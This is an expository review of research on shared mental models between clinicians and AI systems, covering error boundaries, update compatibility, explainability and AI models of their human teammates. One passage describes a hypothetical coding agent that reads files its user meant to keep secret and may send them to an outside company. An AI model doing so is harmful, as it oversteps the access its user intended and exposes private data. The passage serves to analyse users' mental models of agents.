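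Onboarding provides knowledge only about the AI, and much of it would count as knowledge of equipment in a human team. Doctors learn what goes into the system, how well it works and how it fails. The closest they come to knowledge of a teammate is finding out whose standards the network learned, which is like knowing where a colleague trained.

From onboarding, the pathologist learned much less about the AI's goals and methods than about its reliability. Judith Orasanu's 1990 definition of a shared mental model included teammates' goals and likely methods. The onboarding slides explained what the developers had optimised the network to do on every tissue slide, but this consultation is meant to help decide whether one man needs treatment. They also explained that the network matches visual patterns, mainly so that strange errors would make more sense. She still doesn't know why it assigned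 pattern 3 to these particular glands, so she cannot check its reasoning as she checked her colleague's remark about the edge.

This does not necessarily harm the patient. The pathologists who recalled the rule did better with the assistant even though it had no information about them, and a second grade from a system with different weaknesses can be useful in itself. Trials of whether doctors decide better with AI are needed to measure how much the gaps in the table affect doctors' decisions.

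### Explaining a model to a teammate

Developers can try to convey an AI system's method by making its output explainable. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, base their definition of "explainable" on shared mental models. They picture each team member's mental model as a circle, with the shared model where the circles overlap. In a team of three, every pair of circles may overlap even if no area is common to all three. Some differences between mental models are more dangerous than others. If two nurses each think the other is responsible for giving a drug, the patient gets none. If each thinks it is her own job, they will probably notice when both turn up to do it.

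Merry and colleagues compare explaining an AI with eliciting a human team member's mental model. They define a good explanation as one that expresses the AI's model accurately, in language a particular audience understands, and in a way that helps with a particular purpose. An AI model is explainable if someone can produce such an explanation, so anyone who calls a model explainable must say to whom and for what purpose. For example, a chart of heart-disease risk may explain a statistical model to a family doctor and her patient, but the equation behind it would explain nothing to the patient.

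They apply the definition to LYNA, a neural network that highlights possible cancer in images of lymph nodes. The highlights are useful for finding the cancer, but it is less clear that they help a pathologist understand why the network picked out one area and not another. The definition is stricter than the example suggests. It counts an expression of a model as accurate only if someone could use it to reproduce the model's results, and a pathologist cannot work out from the highlights on one slide what the network would highlight on the next.

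Even a good explanation would teach the doctor about the AI's model but teach the AI nothing about the doctor's, because the audience is always human. An explanation also doesn't make the two models more alike. For example, it might show the pathologist very clearly that the network relies on an image feature she would never use.

### Does the word "team" mislead?

In 2024, Lana Tikhomirov, Carolyn Semmler and colleagues at the University of Adelaide published *Medical artificial intelligence for clinicians: the lost cognitive perspective* in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to *Clinical Cognition in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the paper, they call it misleading to describe clinicians and AI as a team that achieves more together, because human teams rely on shared understanding and shared ways of thinking, which a clinician and an AI do not have.

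Their argument starts from how doctors make a diagnosis. Experienced clinicians can be accurate with limited time and information because they pick out the few cues that matter and ignore the rest. The University of Adelaide's *Bridging the chasm between technology and clinicians* (2024) gives the example of a radiologist who becomes more or less sensitive to certain features of a scan after reading the patient's symptoms on the request form. An AI system learns from anything in its training data that correlates with the right label, even if it has no medical meaning. If one hospital treats sicker patients and prints its name on every scan, a network may learn to treat the name as a sign of disease. Clinicians can also question whether what they learned is valid, which a model cannot do with its dataset.

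Doctors find it hard to predict when an AI will go wrong. Greater accuracy may not help, because a more accurate system may reach its answers in ways that are even less like a doctor's. Tikhomirov suggests using AI "more like a clinical drug rather than a device". Doctors can prescribe a drug based on good evidence about whom it helps and what side effects it has. Using AI in this way would not require it to understand the doctor.

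The gland that the prostate network split in two is a good example of what Tikhomirov and her colleagues mean. But people can share a mental model without thinking alike if their expectations agree, as the surgeon's and the anaesthetist's do. The pathologist and the assistant don't share one because the assistant has no such expectations. Part of the argument also depends on the kind of system. A network that takes in only an image lacks the context on the request form. A system that also reads the form has some of that context, but still has no information about the doctor who will read its answer.

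The pathologist and the assistant count as a team in the National Academies' sense because they depend on each other. She uses its grade, and its grade affects the patient only through her report. Tikhomirov and her colleagues are right that the word "team" suggests more than mutual dependence. Some doctors avoid the word. A dermatologist interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* called AI "just another tool", though a harder one to interpret. Ong, Merle and colleagues, who include clinicians and aviation experts, prefer "digital copilot". That term implies a lot, since a human copilot knows what the captain is trying to do.

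### Rehearsing with an AI teammate

In *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, Shaikh and Eppich (2026) take the opposite view from the Adelaide group and want clinicians to train with AI as a teammate. In healthcare simulation, staff rehearse an emergency or an operation and then discuss how it went. AI already generates scenarios and analyses performance, but Shaikh and Eppich want it to take part in the scenario as well. They imagine an operation in 2030 in which an AI system combines brain scan findings and suggests a course of action. Some of the surgical team disagree with the suggestion, and the team has to decide what to do.

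They expect a team to have more trouble agreeing about goals, roles and abilities when its members do not understand how one of them reasons or how much it knows. To address this, they propose a briefing before each scenario on the AI's role, scope and known limitations, and a debriefing afterwards for the team to examine any mistaken expectations. They also want a team's transactive memory to cover what the AI knows and when to trust it. Clinicians would practise asking the AI for information it might not otherwise provide, and trainers would deliberately expose them to its errors so they could learn to overrule it without harming a patient.

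Those errors could come from real events. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* proposes using past cases in which a system's performance got worse, such as a period when the share of correct alerts from a widely used sepsis-warning program fell. Rehearsal has an advantage over slides. One of the pathologists in the 2021 study found it hard to absorb the onboarding material without seeing how people used the tools. But nobody knows yet whether skills learned in these simulations would carry over to a real ward. Shaikh and Eppich call for studies that follow trainees into practice, and note that existing checklists for rating teamwork do not cover decisions to override an AI.

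The proposal is still mostly one-sided, because clinicians are briefed about the AI but the AI is not briefed about them. Shaikh and Eppich describe AI teammates as able to adapt to a team's decisions, but they do not say what an AI should learn about the people in the team or how trainers could check that it had. They also want the simulated AI to communicate and fail as real clinical systems do. That is sensible if the aim is to prepare people for real hospitals, but it means the simulated AI will have no more information about its teammates than the real one has.

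A debriefing among people can change what everyone expects. When one of the participants is an AI, the people leave with a better idea of how it behaves, but the AI changes only if its developers use what the people said. The developers of the prostate assistant did something like this when they retrained the network in response to pathologists' questions.

Simulation could still help the human members of a team understand one another. In the imagined operation, the surgeon may trust the AI's reading of the scans while the anaesthetist does not, and neither may realise this until they have to make a decision during surgery. A briefing gives them the same account of what the AI can do, and a rehearsal lets each see when the other would overrule it.

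## The view that people need only an accurate model of the AI

On one view, a human-AI team has what it needs if its human members know when to overrule the AI, which clinicians can learn from onboarding slides or simulated emergencies. The AI is an instrument, and its user has to know where it fails because the user is responsible for the result. Similarly, a navigator who doesn't know that iron deflects a compass needle may run aground, but the compass doesn't need any information about the navigator.

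Two groups of researchers support this view for different reasons. Critics of the word "teammate" argue that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Computer scientists who study how people use AI advice still call the person and the AI a team, and have shown how much the team can gain when the person can predict the AI's mistakes. Few in either group would insist that people need only an accurate model of the AI, but researchers can test that claim. If it is true, giving the AI a model of the person would add little once the person's model of the AI is accurate.

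### Tool or teammate

In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman bases his case mainly on responsibility. Computers are never legally or morally liable. Neil Armstrong had plenty of automation when he landed on the Moon, but he was in charge and the Lunar Module was not his partner. The US Air Force replaced the term "unmanned aerial vehicle" with "remotely piloted vehicle" to make clear who is responsible for what a drone does.

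His other main argument is that designers who picture the computer as a teammate tend to imitate human abilities and neglect what computers do better. One team programmed a rescue robot to send text messages describing what its camera showed, although the operators could have learned more, and faster, from the picture itself. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, traces Shneiderman's position back to Douglas Engelbart's 1962 plan for augmenting human abilities, and the opposing position to J. C. R. Licklider, who pictured the computer as a colleague.

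Clifford Nass, a Stanford psychologist, came to doubt the teammate idea after helping to popularise it. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) tested the claim that people readily form team relationships with computers, using 56 participants. Other studies by his group showed that people respond socially to computers with human-like features. Shneiderman objects that people's willingness to respond this way doesn't make human-like designs the best ones, and he was pleased to find Nass later writing, with Victoria Groom, that "robots fail as teammates". Groom and Nass argued that calling a robot a teammate encourages people to treat it as they would a human colleague, and that they react badly when it disappoints them. They also saw robots' lack of humanlike mental models as a reason to organise people and robots differently, whereas other researchers see it as a reason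 to build those models.

In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) object on moral grounds that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, or at least parties that behave as if they were. They suggest that respect for human dignity may require a sharp distinction between "real and faux peers".

Most researchers disagree, according to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the dispute. Some reply that a teammate need not be human, perform like a human or perform perfectly. Others complain that supporters of the tool metaphor choose easy examples, unlike the complex work that people and machines do in parallel. Shneiderman does discuss one harder case, the Mars rovers, which can detect and avoid obstacles by themselves. He calls them an excellent combination of automation and human control. But dozens of operators at NASA's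 Jet Propulsion Laboratory look after the rovers, and few people who use an AI agent at work could give it that much attention.

Experiments on "human-AI teams" often study something closer to a tool than the name suggests. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) cites a review of 53 such experiments by Hughes and Habli. Nearly half involved what they call an assistant, which takes turns with one person and acts only when that person starts it. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) criticises the usual definition of human-AI teaming for requiring people to perceive the AI as a teammate, which ascribes human characteristics to a computer. The name matters for law and design, but the user of an assistant has to decide whether to accept its suggestions under either name.

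### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied a simple form of that decision in *Beyond Accuracy*. An AI system recommends an action, and the person accepts or overrides the recommendation. The person then learns how well the decision turned out and can use this to judge the next recommendation.

The person needs to learn the AI's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. If x is a case and h(x) is the AI's answer, the error boundary is a function f that is true when h(x) is correct and false otherwise. The person's mental model is a similar function m, which is true for the cases in which she trusts the AI. Where f and m differ, she accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. The error boundary differs from the AI's decision boundary, which separates, for example, the patients it labels high-risk from those it labels low-risk.

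The person and the AI may have different information about a case. A doctor may know that a patient doesn't take his tablets, a fact missing from the electronic record, while the AI may have newer test results than the doctor has. The doctor must then describe the AI's mistakes in terms of the information she has.

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether each of 100 patients needs a costly follow-up programme. An AI system gives the right answer for 90 of them. Its ten errors are all on young patients with low blood pressure, so she can recognise these cases in advance. On her own, she would be right 80% of the time for every type of patient.

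If she takes over exactly those ten cases, the AI gets the other 90 right and she can expect to get eight of the ten right, for a total of 98. If she takes over ten cases at random, on average only one will be a case the AI gets wrong. The AI then gets 81 of the remaining 90 right and she again gets eight, for a total of 89, one fewer than the AI would have gotten right alone.

Between these extremes, if the AI would be wrong on k of the ten cases she takes over, the team can expect 88 + k correct decisions. The team does better than the AI alone if k is at least three, so her knowledge of the boundary can be rough and still be useful.

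The example also depends on her skill in the cases where the AI fails. If young patients with low blood pressure are difficult for doctors too, and she gets only three of the ten right, the team can get at most 93 right.

### Which boundaries people can learn

Bansal and colleagues expected a boundary to be harder to learn if its description was complicated, the errors were random, or there were many features to track. They tested this with a game in which players judge whether objects on an assembly line are defective. An AI system called Marvin recommends an answer, and the player can either accept it or press a "compute" button that supplies the right one. The player earns 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earns nothing for using the button.

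The researchers decided at random which objects counted as defective, so players could not learn to do the task themselves. The only way to earn much was to learn when Marvin was wrong. Each version of the game had 25 players, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

On average, players came closer to the best possible score as the game went on, but one player's learning was uneven. Marvin was wrong about all small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override it on those but kept trusting it on small blue ones. After several losses, she learned to override it on small blue circles too, then made another mistake on a red one. She treated all small circles alike only after about 45 rounds.

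Players did worse when Marvin's errors fell into two unrelated groups, such as red squares and small circles, than when they formed one. They also did worse when the objects had more visible features. But when the errors formed a single group, scores rose as the researchers added conditions to its description, for instance by narrowing it from small objects to small circles. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. A narrower group may also leave more cases in which the player can safely accept Marvin's recommendation.

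Random errors were the most damaging. In some versions, Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects in the faulty group, and always right about the rest. Players still improved, though more slowly as the errors became less regular. In another version, he was wrong about 85% of the faulty group and 15% of everything else. Players hardly improved, and only about half of their decisions were right.

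The payoffs may explain part of that last result. When Marvin was always right outside the faulty group, accepting his advice there earned 4 cents. When he was wrong 15% of the time, accepting it earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. Someone who computed every answer gave up very little, so some players may have understood Marvin well enough and decided his advice was not worth the risk.

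The researchers also discarded the quarter of players with the lowest scores to exclude people who weren't trying, but this may have removed some who tried and could not learn. The results therefore probably overstate how well people can learn a boundary, though the comparison between easy and hard boundaries is more reliable.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should consider the error boundary when they choose between models. If two models are about equally accurate, the one with more regular mistakes is the better choice, and it may produce a better team even if it is slightly less accurate. *Navigating AI Errors* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, July 2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

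### When an update moves the boundary

A person who has learned an AI's error boundary can lose the benefit when the developers improve the AI. Suppose an update raises the system in the example from 90 correct answers to 95. It now makes no errors on young patients with low blood pressure, but it makes five new errors on other patients. Nobody tells the doctor, so she keeps taking over the same ten cases.

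She gets eight of those ten right, but the new AI would have got all ten right. The AI gets 85 of the other 90 right, and she accepts its five mistakes because it has never been wrong about such patients before. The team's total falls from 98 to 93, although the AI has become more accurate.

| Who decides | AI's correct answers | Doctor's correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI alone | 90 | 0 | 90 |
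| Old AI; doctor takes over its 10 errors | 90 | 8 | 98 |
| Old AI; doctor takes over 10 at random | 81 | 8 | 89 |
| New AI; doctor takes over the same 10 as before | 85 | 8 | 93 |
| New AI alone | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| New AI; doctor takes over its 5 errors | 95 | 4 | 99 |

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, another paper from 2019, Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score to detect this problem. The idea comes from software, where a new version of a program should still work with whatever people built around the old one. The score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Here the old model got 90 right and the new one gets 85 of those right, so compatibility is 85/90, or about 94%. Their experiments showed that an incompatible update can make a team perform worse even if the new model is more accurate.

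A fully compatible update would correct five of the old errors and add no new ones. Compatibility would then be 90/90, and the team would stay at 98 even if the doctor never heard about the update. The total would rise to 99 once she learned which five cases the AI still gets wrong. She could also reach 99 with the incompatible update after learning its new boundary, but compatibility spares her the mistakes she would make while learning. Those mistakes would probably do more harm in a hospital than in the Marvin game, where players found out immediately whether they were right.

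Developers can improve compatibility by training the new model with a penalty for errors in cases that the old model got right, though this may reduce accuracy. The compatibility score treats all new errors alike. Five errors scattered at random and five that form an obvious group both give 85/90, but the doctor would learn to avoid the second kind much sooner.

These results suggest an argument against AI systems that adapt to their users. If an AI changes its behaviour as it learns about the doctor, every adaptation is a small update, and she has to keep relearning when to trust it, whereas a fixed system stays the same while she learns. Supporters of adaptive systems therefore need to show that the benefit of the AI knowing the user outweighs the loss of predictability.

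### Measuring what people believe about an AI

Bansal and colleagues inferred players' mental models from their choices. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) measured such models more directly in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In this theory, the number of questions a student gets right depends on the student's ability minus the difficulty of the questions, plus chance variation. A statistical program can estimate both ability and difficulty from many students' scores on many sets of questions.

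Kelly and colleagues applied the same method to people's guesses about someone else's score. If a person expects an AI to get 11 out of 12 in geography and 4 out of 12 in mathematics, the program can estimate how capable the person thinks the AI is in each subject, whether or not the person is right.

In the experiment, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. The researchers chose language models that matched the human partners' accuracy in each subject, so any difference in people's estimates came from their beliefs about AI. Two-thirds of the participants learned the real scores after each set.

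Participants who received no feedback expected another person to beat them by 0.8 points out of 12 on average, and an AI to beat them by 3.0. Feedback reduced this gap quickly over the first four to six sets, but after all 16 sets, participants with an accurate partner still rated the AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate human.

People also expected an AI's ability to vary less between subjects than it did. They noticed some differences, since a statistical model with a separate ability for each subject fitted their guesses better than a model with only one. But they expected the AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's. After the first round, those with a less accurate AI partner lowered their estimates for all four subjects, including mathematics and video games, where their guesses were already too low on average. Someone who makes this mistake will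 trust an AI too much on its weak subjects and too little on its strong ones.

The participants were not experts, and their only particular reason to study their partner was a small bonus for accurate estimates. Doctors who use the same system every day might learn more. On the other hand, the participants had to learn much less than an error boundary, since they could know that the AI got half its mathematics questions right without knowing which ones.

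*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)* reports a large online study in which people who won more often when playing with an AI agent also judged its abilities more accurately. Their accuracy may not have caused the wins, since they may have learned about the agent by winning or simply been better players. The study also found that understanding the technology behind an AI is not enough and that people need to see how it behaves.

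### Teaching people where an AI fails

Developers can try to teach people an AI's boundary directly if experience teaches it only slowly and imperfectly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test a system on different groups of cases and then tell users how well it does on each. One example is the advice in the prostate assistant's slides that pathologists take its group 1 grades seriously.

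Hussein Mozannar and colleagues have tried to choose the lessons automatically. In one method, people practise on a few example cases, called exemplars, that represent the kinds of case where they should rely on the AI or on themselves. In a later method, a program finds groups of cases where people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group in a short rule. For the doctor in the example, an exemplar would be one young patient with low blood pressure whom the AI had misjudged, while the rule would be not to rely on the AI for such patients. A rule is quicker to learn if the group is easy to describe. Otherwise an exemplar may work better, but the doctor has to work out which other patients it represents, and she may generalise wrongly, as the Marvin player did with the red circles.

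Knowing the AI's weak points is useful only to someone who also knows her own. In *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, Holstein and Satzger (2025) argue that a person with the final say needs three mental models: one of the subject itself, including what the data represent, one of how the AI processes information, and one of where her abilities and the AI's complement each other. They suggest supporting these models with context about the data, explanations of the AI's reasoning, and feedback on performance. These are proposals for future experiments to test. They extend the view by adding to what the person needs to understand, but the person still holds all the models.

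### Systems with no stable boundary

All of this assumes that the AI's error boundary stays stable long enough for people to learn it, which is often not true of general-purpose systems. A chatbot may answer the same question well one day and badly the next, because its answers vary with the wording and partly at random. People use it for many kinds of tasks, and its developers replace the underlying model every few months. In the terms of the Marvin experiments, a chatbot has a complicated error boundary, a very large number of features, random errors and frequent incompatible updates.

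AI agents create a further difficulty because an error boundary classifies single answers as right or wrong, while an agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone sees a result. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, point out that such systems are opaque, adapt over time and act for their users across files, applications and websites. In their example, a programmer lists secret files in a ".gitignore" file, which tells version-control software to leave them out, and may assume that a coding agent cannot read them either. If the agent can read them, it may send them to an outside company, and the programmer's model of the agent is dangerously wrong even if the agent's work is flawless.

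Researchers have begun to study what users believe about agents. Sanchez and colleagues list work by Brachman and others (2025) on what users know and want to know about an agentic chatbot, and by Petridis and others (2026) on how people communicate long pieces of work to humans and to AI. Differences in method make the results hard to compare, as they do in research on human teams.

Supporters can reply that the person doesn't have to learn the AI's whole error boundary in advance if the AI signals, case by case, how far to trust it. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, developed this idea for military coalitions, whose members may have to use each other's AI systems with no time to practise. Tomsett and colleagues accept that people will find complex error boundaries hard to understand and that new conditions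 will make the boundaries unpredictable, so they want each answer to come with an explanation and an estimate of its uncertainty.

In their example, an image classifier identifies enemy vehicles for an analyst. The explanation shows that it relied on a vehicle's camouflage pattern. The analyst doubts the answer because she knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles. Later the enemy introduces a new pattern. The classifier now reports high epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge, because the image is unlike anything in its training data. An explanation alone could have misled her, since the classifier has no sound basis for one. Aleatoric uncertainty, by contrast, comes from chance or ambiguity in the case itself, and more training data would not remove it.

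This reply holds only if the signals are reliable. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that some methods of explaining neural networks fail basic checks, and that estimating epistemic uncertainty is still difficult. An AI that gives a wrong answer with high confidence would also wrongly signal that the answer can be trusted. The analyst would then also need to learn when the uncertainty estimates fail.

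Developers can also make the boundary simpler by limiting what a general-purpose system does. A hospital could use a chatbot only to summarise referral letters, test it thoroughly on those, and keep the same version until staff had learned about its replacement. This would fit Shneiderman's idea of a tool, though the hospital would give up much of the system's generality.

These methods are harder to apply to the programmer's mistake about the secret files, because the agent may have had no uncertainty to report. A supporter of the view can say that the programmer only needed a better model of the agent, one that covered what it can read and where it sends data. That model would have prevented the leak, but the programmer would still have to foresee every file, habit and preference that might matter, because the agent would not know which files its user considers secret.

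## The view that the AI must also model the people it works with

Some researchers argue that a human-AI team cannot have a shared mental model unless the AI has a model of the human. For example, a coding agent can be stopped from leaking its user's secret files by teaching the user more about the agent, or by giving the agent a model of the user.

Andrews, Lilly, Srivastava and Feigh argue in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* that the AI must also model the people it works with. A shared mental model exists where teammates' knowledge overlaps, so one member cannot have it alone. A doctor who understands a diagnostic program well still has only her own mental model of it. To share one with her, the program would need a task model and a team model. Most AI systems have some kind of task model, because doing a job requires some knowledge of it. But a system designed for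 one task usually makes no inferences about the people using it, so it has no team model.

The AI's team model also has to include the person's view of the AI. Suppose the pathologist assumes that the prostate assistant has processed her deeper cuts, when it has processed only the first slide. An assistant that modeled only the case and her grading habits would miss this mistake. To correct her, it would also need to track what she thinks it has processed. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend "theory of mind".

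These layers could go on forever, since her view of the assistant may include its view of her. In his 2023 review of the National Academies report, Ryan Quandt says an AI teammate must be aware of its own task, aware that its partner is aware of theirs, aware that the partner is aware of this, and so on without end. A footnote makes this requirement easier to meet, since each member only has to assume that the others are handling their tasks in a similarly rational way.

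The National Academies report bases the two-way view on what a teammate has to do. It cites NASA research that sets three conditions for teams of people and automation: the two must communicate in both directions about the mission's goals and the reasons for them, people must be able to see what the automation is doing and why, and the operator must be able to redistribute the work. It also cites a 2016 argument by Forbus that an AI system needs to model people's intentions to work well with them. The committee admitted that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being effective teammates, but it wanted developers to aim for that.

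The committee thought that people would still need a model of the AI even if the AI had a better model of them. It expected human-AI teams to outperform people or AI alone only if the people could predict the AI's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input and control it in time. It also wanted a human in charge. This view therefore adds the AI's model of the person to everything that people must learn under the previous view.

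### Where each member's model comes from

Andrews and colleagues describe how a shared model could form in the smallest possible team, one person and one AI system. Their diagram also includes the team's surroundings and a "researcher", who stands for anyone who designs the system. Outside the laboratory, this would be a team of engineers. The person and the AI each have a task model and a team model, and four things shape these models.

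- Prior knowledge: the person brings skills and habits from the rest of life. The AI may bring nothing except what its designers gave it.
- The task environment: both can learn by doing the work. An AI might do so through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the rewards they bring, or its understanding of the task may be fixed before it starts.
- The researcher: he or she trains the person and explains the task, but has much more influence over the AI and may design all of its behaviour by hand.
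- The teammate: each learns about the other as they work together, through an interface that limits what they can find out.

As a person and an AI work together and settle disagreements, their models should come to produce the same predictions about the task and about each other. The parts that produce matching predictions are the shared mental model. In a larger team, the same happens between every pair of members who share responsibilities. Two AI systems can also share a memory directly, which makes it hard to say whether they are two teammates or one.

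The prostate assistant's information about pathologists came only from its developers, who filled the researcher's role. When Andrews and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of little work on how the conversations and arguments people use to build shared models might carry over to a team with an AI.

They also partly accept the view that people only need to learn about the AI. Much of an AI system is fixed, such as the commands it accepts or the order in which it and the person take turns. The AI cannot adapt to the person on these points, so the person has to form correct expectations. The test of the person's model here is how accurately it describes the AI's fixed behaviour.

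### A definition that doesn't require a mind

In 2010, Jonker and colleagues defined two mental models as similar to the extent that they give equivalent answers to a set of questions. The answers can be numbers or whole sentences, provided there is a sound way to tell whether two of them are equivalent. It may seem odd to say that a program has a mental model, but this definition avoids the problem by treating people and AI systems alike.

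Suppose a robot carries supplies around a hospital ward, and a researcher asks the robot and a nurse the same ten questions. Six are about the task, such as which room should get its delivery first, and four are about the team, such as whether the nurse accepts interruptions while giving out drugs. The robot and the nurse give equivalent answers to five of the six task questions, but the robot has no answer to any of the team questions.

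- Similarity on all ten questions: 5 / 10 = 0.5
- Similarity on the task questions alone: 5 / 6 = 0.83

The definition compares only the nurse's and the robot's answers, though the nurse may answer from memory and the robot from a database. A machine can therefore count as having a model whether or not it understands anything. This fits the purpose of a shared model, since teammates coordinate by having compatible expectations, wherever those expectations come from.

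The definition has two weaknesses. The score depends on which questions the developer asks, so asking only about rooms and routes would make the robot look like a better teammate than it is. The definition may also be too broad, because a timetable on the wall contains the answers to some of the same questions. Andrews and colleagues would exclude the timetable, since they reserve the word "model" for lasting knowledge that its holder can run to produce predictions.

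The researcher also needs a way to get answers from the AI. A system built on logical rules can print what it has stored, but a neural network usually has no such record. Andrews and colleagues suggest asking both the human and the AI direct, factual questions about the task and the team. In 2022 they knew of no study that had measured the mental models of both members of a human-AI team. Today's language models can answer such questions in words, though their answers may not match what they later do.

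### Building the AI's model of a person

The most direct approach is to write the model down. In 2017 Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams proposed a framework in which a robot keeps records of its teammates' goals, roles, capabilities and beliefs, and updates them by logical rules. For example, if an alarm sounds while a medic is in the room, a rule could add "the medic knows about the alarm" to the robot's records, so the robot would not waste her time by telling her. The framework also estimates how busy people are from their heart rates, so that the robot can tell who needs help.

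An engineer can read such records and see why the robot stayed silent. Gervits and colleagues built a version for several robots and tested it in a virtual task with human participants. In 2020 they claimed the first experimental support for the benefits of shared mental models in teams of people and artificial agents. Andrews and colleagues object that neither project compared the robot's records with what the people actually believed. If the medic was wearing headphones, for example, the robot's record of what she knows could be wrong, and the record becomes part of a shared model only if it is accurate. Gervits and colleagues left that comparison to later work.

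An AI can also infer how a person thinks from what the person does. Walsh and Feigh tried this with a map-based decision task set in Chicago and Houston. They trained a program to tell, from behaviour alone, whether a person was deciding in an "analytic" way or a "heuristic" one, which takes shortcuts. Its estimated error rate was 7.8% for the Chicago task but 19.1% for Houston, where it mistook 85 of 358 heuristic cases for analytic ones. People became more predictable as they got used to the task, so a model based on someone's first few decisions may need revising.

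An AI that can recognise a person's strategy could offer help that suits it. Walsh and Feigh tested two decision aids, each of which cut the information on offer from 600 items to 300. The heuristic aid reduced the number of attributes to consider from six to three, and the analytic aid reduced the number of options from 100 to 50. People who received an aid became more accurate, while those who received none did not. The heuristic aid also made decisions faster without making them worse. The aids were useful, but these results do not show that an aid works better when it matches the person's own strategy, which is the benefit that modelling the individual is supposed to bring.

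Model reconciliation uses a model of the person to decide what to explain. Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues developed the method in 2017 for robots whose plans puzzle their human partners. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes it as updating the person's model until the robot's decision is the best one in both models. The aim is to make as few changes to the person's model as possible.

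Suppose a robot and a person are searching a building after an earthquake. The person has the original floor plan, but the robot has found rubble on three of the four routes to a room.

| Route | Length | Person's model | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, through the left-hand door | 20 m | Open | Blocked |
| B, through the left-hand door | 35 m | Open | Blocked |
| C, around the back | 50 m | Open | Open |
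| D, through the basement | 70 m | Open | Blocked |

The robot takes route C, and the person wonders why it did not take A, which is 30 metres shorter. If the robot reports only that A is blocked, B still looks better than C to the person. If it reports that A and B are both blocked, C becomes the shortest open route in the person's model too. The blockage on D does not affect the choice, so the smallest sufficient explanation includes only the blockages on A and B.

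Let H be the person's model. The robot looks for the smallest set of changes E, drawn from the differences between the two models, that makes its plan optimal in H once the person has accepted E. This saves time, but it leaves the person with a false belief about the basement. If the ceiling on route C later collapses, the person may send the robot to route D. A short explanation makes the two models agree about one plan, but that may not be enough for the next.

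Nikolaidis and Shah adapted cross-training for a person and a robot, who practise a task together and then swap roles. When the person takes over the robot's part, the robot can learn how the person would like it done, and the person learns what the job is like from the robot's side. The method is attractive because both members learn from the same practice, but it only suits work in which each can do the other's job, at least in a simulation.

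Role-swapping is related to research on learning from demonstration. In inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, a program infers which goals would best explain a person's actions. Researchers mostly use this to teach a robot a task, but Andrews and colleagues point out that the robot could use the same knowledge to predict its teammate. They cite a 2018 study in which such a program predicted human driving more accurately than two simpler methods. In a 2020 study, another program learned both what several people's demonstrations had in common and each person's individual style, which a team model needs to describe a particular teammate. These methods often need many demonstrations, and researchers have mostly tested them on tasks much tidier than real work.

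### Finding mismatches between human teammates

An AI that models several people can also compare them with one another. Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, propose a coach that watches an operation and works out whether the surgical team has a misunderstanding.

One of their examples concerns protamine, a drug that reverses the effect of the blood thinner heparin at the end of heart surgery. The anaesthetist has to give protamine over five to ten minutes because a single large dose can cause a life-threatening reaction. Heparin always goes in all at once, so a trainee may assume that protamine does too. A sterile drape separates the trainee from the surgeon, who may not see the mistake in time.

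The coach cannot observe what the trainee believes, so it calculates how well each possible belief explains the trainee's actions. Seo and colleagues assume that trainees who understand the procedure are more likely to talk to the surgeon beforehand. Suppose the probability of speaking in any one minute is 0.6 for a trainee who understands the procedure and 0.3 for a trainee who doesn't. The coach starts by treating the two cases as equally likely, and the trainee then says nothing for two minutes.

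- If the trainee understands: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- If the trainee does not: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- Probability of a misunderstanding: 0.49 / (0.16 + 0.49) = 0.75

The coach now has reason to warn the surgeon, though a competent but shy trainee would have prompted the same warning.

Seo and colleagues simulated 300 operations, 155 of them with a misunderstanding. By the time the surgeon asked for the drug, the program had detected 119 of the 155, or 76.8%. Its overall accuracy at that point was 66.3%, which implies that it raised a false alarm in about 65 of the 145 operations where the trainee understood the procedure. About a third of its warnings would therefore be wrong. They consider false alarms less serious than missed errors when a life is at stake, but a surgical team may start to ignore the program's warnings if so many are wrong.

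In the other simulation, a nurse might fetch the wrong item during surgery. The program detected 75.9% of the misunderstandings from a few steps around the request, and 98.5% when it had a record of the whole task, but by then a warning would have been too late. Both simulations were also easier than real life, because the program interpreted the simulated staff's behaviour using the same rules that generated it.

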